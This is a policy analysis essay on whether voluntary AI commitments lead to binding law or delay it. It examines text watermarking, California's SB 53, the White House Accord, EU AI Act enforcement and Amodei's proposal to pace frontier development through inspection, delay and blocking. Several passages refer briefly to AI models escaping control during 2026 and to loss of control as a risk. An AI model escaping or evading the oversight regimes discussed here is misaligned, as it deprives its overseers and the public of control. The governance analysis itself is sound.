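Researchers could use open-weight models to measure how often tests before release miss dangerous abilities. For every major open model released in a given year, they could list the dangerous abilities its developer reported and count any others that outsiders found over the next twelve months. They would need to separate abilities in the original model from ones that users added through further training. A low count would support relying on tests before release, while a high count would suggest that thresholds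 based on those tests take effect too late, for closed models as well as open ones.

A decision on the research exemption would settle more about agents and unreleased models in the EU than any experiment could. If the Commission opens proceedings and the courts uphold its authority over tests that harm outsiders, the Act will cover the most serious events of 2026. If the exemption protects such tests, companies will have no duty under the Act to contain a model until they move it out of research.

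## Do soft instruments lead to binding law or delay it?

Unreleased models, downloaded copies and agents will stay largely out of reach unless governments pass stronger rules. Soft instruments could make such rules more or less likely. The stepping-stone hypothesis is that companies learn what works through voluntary practice, and legislators then write it into law. The delay hypothesis is that a voluntary promise reassures legislators and voters enough that they take no further action.

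If voluntary commitments lead to binding law, we would expect later laws to reuse their content and most leading companies to already follow the practice when the law arrives. If they delay law, we would expect companies to make them when legislators are closest to acting, opponents of regulation to cite them as a reason to wait, and companies to back out once public attention has moved on.

Wildeford describes how Google promised in 2018 to stop developing AI for weapons or surveillance, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Google withdrew the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, and no US law had made it binding in the meantime. This is much as the delay hypothesis predicts, but Congress might never have passed such a law even without the promise, so the case doesn't prove that the promise prevented one.

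Laws also have causes other than soft instruments. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House commitments, so those commitments can't explain why the EU decided to regulate AI. At most, they influenced some of the Act's details.

### Text watermarking from 2022 to 2026

Text watermarking makes a good test because OpenAI had a method long before any law required one. Aaronson proposed it while working there in 2022. OpenAI's White House commitment of July 2023 covered only audio and images, not text. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year. People at OpenAI disagreed about releasing them, since marking text seemed responsible but could cost money. According to Search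 Engine Journal, OpenAI scrapped the plan after a survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if its text were watermarked.

Most large providers began marking text only when the EU's duty to do so took effect in August 2026. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes the rollout as a response to Article 50 of the AI Act. Anthropic started with new Claude models in August. On 5 October, OpenAI announced text watermarks in the EU for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026). Both developers cite the Act as their reason. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that Anthropic disclosed the change in a help-centre update instead of a product announcement, and that users can't turn the watermark off.

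OpenAI marks text by default only in the EU, although it sells the same product elsewhere. If years of voluntary work had persuaded the company that it should mark text, it would have little reason to limit the marking to the EU. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but this is weaker evidence of its motives, because the company says it has no durable way to limit the mark by region and will keep evaluating other approaches.

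The law also dealt with the problem that OpenAI's survey had identified, that users who dislike watermarks can move to a rival. They have fewer alternatives if every large provider has to add one. Ng had hoped a joint pledge would remove this competitive pressure, but the pledge left out text, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

A large company can evidently choose to watermark text without being legally required to. Google had put SynthID into Gemini by 2024, when it had no legal duty to do so. It may have been preparing early for the AI Act, which entered into force that August, but the deadline for marking was still two years away.

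Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic followed Google's example until the law required it. This fits poorly with the theory Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice spreads because rivals want to compete for staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in it. Such pressure may well spread practices that researchers admire, but it didn't spread this one, which many customers disliked.

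Google supplied the technique for Claude's watermark, which is a version of SynthID. The history therefore supports half of the stepping-stone hypothesis. Voluntary research gave companies a workable way to comply, but most of them didn't use it until they had to.

There is little sign that the 2023 White House promise delayed the European duty, but in the US it may have influenced what the law left out. California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text, which is roughly the scope of the promise. Legislators may have taken that scope from the promise, whose largest gap was text, or they may have thought text too hard to mark.

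### From Seoul to statute

Safety frameworks became law faster than Wildeford's comparison with aviation would suggest. Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, and at Seoul in May 2024 sixteen organisations promised to write their own. In July 2025, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models included a safety framework among its measures for developers whose models pose systemic risk. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports Amodei's point in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their policies though federal law still didn't require it. That September, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

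A practice that one company adopted voluntarily became a legal duty in its home state a little over two years later. The order of events and the content both fit the stepping-stone hypothesis. The third prediction, that most companies would already comply, held only in part, because six of the sixteen Seoul signatories had not clearly published a framework by then.

California's SB 53 leaves out the most demanding part of the Seoul promise, which was to abandon a model that is too risky. The law makes the documentation binding, but a company's framework need not include a promise to stop, so the decision to halt remains with the company.

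A law of this kind can also encourage companies to promise less. Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked embarrassment. Since January, a large developer in California has also risked a penalty, and the easiest way to avoid one is to write a framework that is hard to break. In February, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, mainly the behaviour of rivals, and no public evidence connects the change to the law. But the incentive exists whatever Anthropic's motives were. Legislators could reduce it by setting a minimum standard of their own, so that companies couldn't reduce their legal risk by promising less.

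### Washington

The American federal government turned voluntary AI commitments into binding requirements once, and the requirements lasted less than fifteen months. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that built on the White House commitments and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A president can issue or rescind an executive order quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress.

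Since then, much of the federal argument has been about pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws. A 2025 Senate draft would have stopped states from passing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Republicans were trying again. Trump then signed an order meant to curtail state AI laws, but Republican and Democratic states kept legislating, according to *AI*, a newsletter for investors (Parekh, 2026).

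Supporters of pre-emption now offer more in exchange than they did in 2025. The ten-year ban came with no federal AI law to replace the state ones. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

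Congress had passed none of these by early December 2026. Still, the sequence suggests that voluntary promises can lead indirectly to federal law. State laws such as SB 53, which grew out of voluntary frameworks, gave companies a reason to want one national rule, and that gave supporters of regulation something to bargain with. The hacking incidents of the summer surely also increased what those supporters could demand in return, so the state laws were only part of the cause.

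### The White House Accord

The best American evidence for the delay hypothesis came two weeks after reports of that Senate draft. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text sets out four layers of control, among them checks by evaluators from outside the company and independent oversight at board level. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in practice it is voluntary (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*).

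The timing fits the view that soft instruments delay law, since the companies signed the accord while demands for regulation were at their height. So does the announcement by David Sacks, Trump's adviser, that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who also signed, told reporters it was only "a start". The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" without specifying them, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

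The accord can't have caused the deadlock in Congress, however, because the deadlock came first. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had already reported on 15 September that legislators had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. The accord could still prolong the deadlock by giving Trump or reluctant senators a reason to say that legislation is unnecessary.

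Democrats won both houses in the midterms and take control in January 2027, and Senate Democrats say AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything they passed (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful and thinks Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction".

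### What the EU can enforce

In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act came first, in 2024, and the voluntary codes followed in 2025 and 2026 to explain how companies could comply with it. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) records that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted the marking code as a way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, days before the marking duty began. Companies evidently sign a voluntary code when they face a legal duty either way and signing makes compliance easier to prove.

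Penalties for breaching the marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). On the same day, the Commission gained its powers to evaluate and restrict general-purpose models and to fine their providers.

So far the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of its powers over these models, by requesting information from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers after the summer's escapes. Powers that are never used soon stop deterring companies, and the planned investigations will be the first real test. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn also applies to models on the market, and it is much less clear that officials could stop a company from training a model or using one in-house.

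Binding law can also be delayed. The Digital Omnibus postponed parts of the marking duty by four to six months, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. But those delays were short and had fixed end dates, while OpenAI's delay in voluntarily marking ChatGPT's text had none.

### The pacing letter and Amodei's plan

Some AI company employees are now calling for powers that neither the EU nor California has. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The economics blog Noahpinion describes pacing as slowing AI on purpose to gain time for other precautions, such as better security around biology laboratories. The main dispute is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same.

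Amodei took up the idea in September and set out a plan for legislation on 30 November. Companies would assess the risks of every new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each company. Parekh compares them with the examiners that bank regulators station in banks.

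The government could block releases, internal use and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would control the pace of the whole industry by stopping models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. He prefers this to a cap on computing power because it would let developers move faster by making their models safer. Parekh thinks the two measures together come close to "a license to train".

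The plan also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. If a company finishes such a model every 120 days, each new model can help for half of that time under a 60-day wait and a quarter of it under a 90-day wait. If AI help cuts the cycle to 60 days, a 60-day wait prevents the new model from helping with its immediate successor at all. A fixed wait therefore restrains development more as development speeds up. Research would continue during the wait, because staff could still use the previous model.

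Anthropic has adopted its own wait, but it lasts only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. In the example with a 120-day cycle, a 14-day wait leaves the new model available to help for 88% of the cycle. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

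The gap between 14 days and 60 is unusually direct evidence of what voluntary action can achieve. Amodei runs the company and thinks a much longer wait would be safer, yet he adopted less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants Congress to require. That makes sense if a wait hurts a company more when its rivals don't have to wait. He draws the same conclusion, writing that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

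Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay was very useful if most of those issues were serious, but the company hasn't published a breakdown that would let outsiders judge.

### Objections to the plan

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (National Review) that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks's 2025 charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic has some merit when applied to this plan, because Anthropic already follows a weaker version of several of the rules and could meet them more easily than a newcomer. But a ban on using your best model for two or three months most disadvantages the company with the best model, which at the moment is often Anthropic.

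Another objection is that officials could abuse a power to block training. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and an administration that dislikes a company could declare its next model unacceptably risky. Amodei's answer is a defined administrative process to rule out arbitrary and secret decisions. That would help only if courts could review decisions quickly, since a blocked model may be out of date after a year of litigation.

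Pacing could also let China catch up. Amodei would combine it with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued the other side on China all year, according to Parekh. Nvidia sells the chips, so it also has an interest, but whether export controls work is a separate question. If they leak badly, a law that slows only American companies would shrink those companies' lead. MIRI wants China to join a halt instead and considers anything less too weak.

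Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an alternative in which developers would share limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and raise them only as safeguards prove effective. Parekh points out that they gave no role to government and named no waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI had already been more cautious than Anthropic about government power in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's earlier proposal could not block a deployment, whereas Anthropic's framework would let the government do so. The institute also warned that most of what OpenAI's regime would need, including qualified assessors and agreed thresholds, didn't yet exist. The same is largely true of Amodei's proposal.

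### Inspecting, delaying, blocking and punishing

| Measure | Inspect | Delay | Block | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Outside evaluators, if the company agrees | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Reports to the state, but no audits | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Documents and evaluations of models | No waiting period | Restriction or withdrawal from the market | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
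| Amodei's plan (proposed) | Mandatory tests and evaluators inside the company | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next | Releases, internal use and training | Leaves companies open to lawsuits |

These powers don't substitute for one another. Inspectors who find a dangerous model can do little if no one has the authority to block it, and an agency that can block models but not inspect them has to guess which ones to block. Fines work well for the marking duty, where a missing watermark does limited damage and the company can fix it. They work poorly for catastrophes, for the same reasons lawsuits do.

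Delay's advantage over the other three is that it doesn't require anyone to have found a danger. A waiting period gives testers more time with a model that has passed every test so far, which makes them more likely to discover a rare or hidden ability. Delay is also the crudest of the four, because safe models have to wait as long as dangerous ones. The employees' letter is mainly about making delay possible, while the September Senate draft would add the power to block.

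### Telling the two hypotheses apart

To learn whether voluntary promises lead to binding law or delay it, researchers need to estimate what legislators would have done without them. Counting how many promises later became law isn't enough. Companies tend to make promises on subjects where pressure for a law is already high, so a promise and a law may share a cause.

Researchers could start with lobbying records. Each time a legislature considers a bill that would make an existing promise binding, they could record whether the companies that made the promise supported the bill, opposed it or stayed neutral. A company that sees its promise as a step towards law should at least tolerate such bills. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is one example consistent with that view. If most signatories lobby against laws that require only what they have already promised, they probably value the promise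 because it isn't law.

Researchers could also study what legislators say about the accord, which is recent enough to follow from the start, through committee debates, votes and any veto message in 2027. If officials turn its four layers of control into a rule, or a bill borrows them, the accord was a step toward binding law. If previously undecided senators cite it when they vote against a bill, or Trump cites it in a veto, that would be good evidence of delay. Citations by people who had always opposed regulation would be much weaker evidence, because they would have voted the same way without the accord.

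Text watermarking offers another check that needs no access to anyone's papers. OpenAI now has the system running in the EU, so extending it should cost fairly little. If the company starts marking ChatGPT's text by default in countries with no such law, that would show that a legal duty in one place can create a voluntary practice elsewhere, the reverse of the stepping-stone hypothesis. If it still marks text only in the EU in two years, other governments that want the marks will probably have to pass their own laws.
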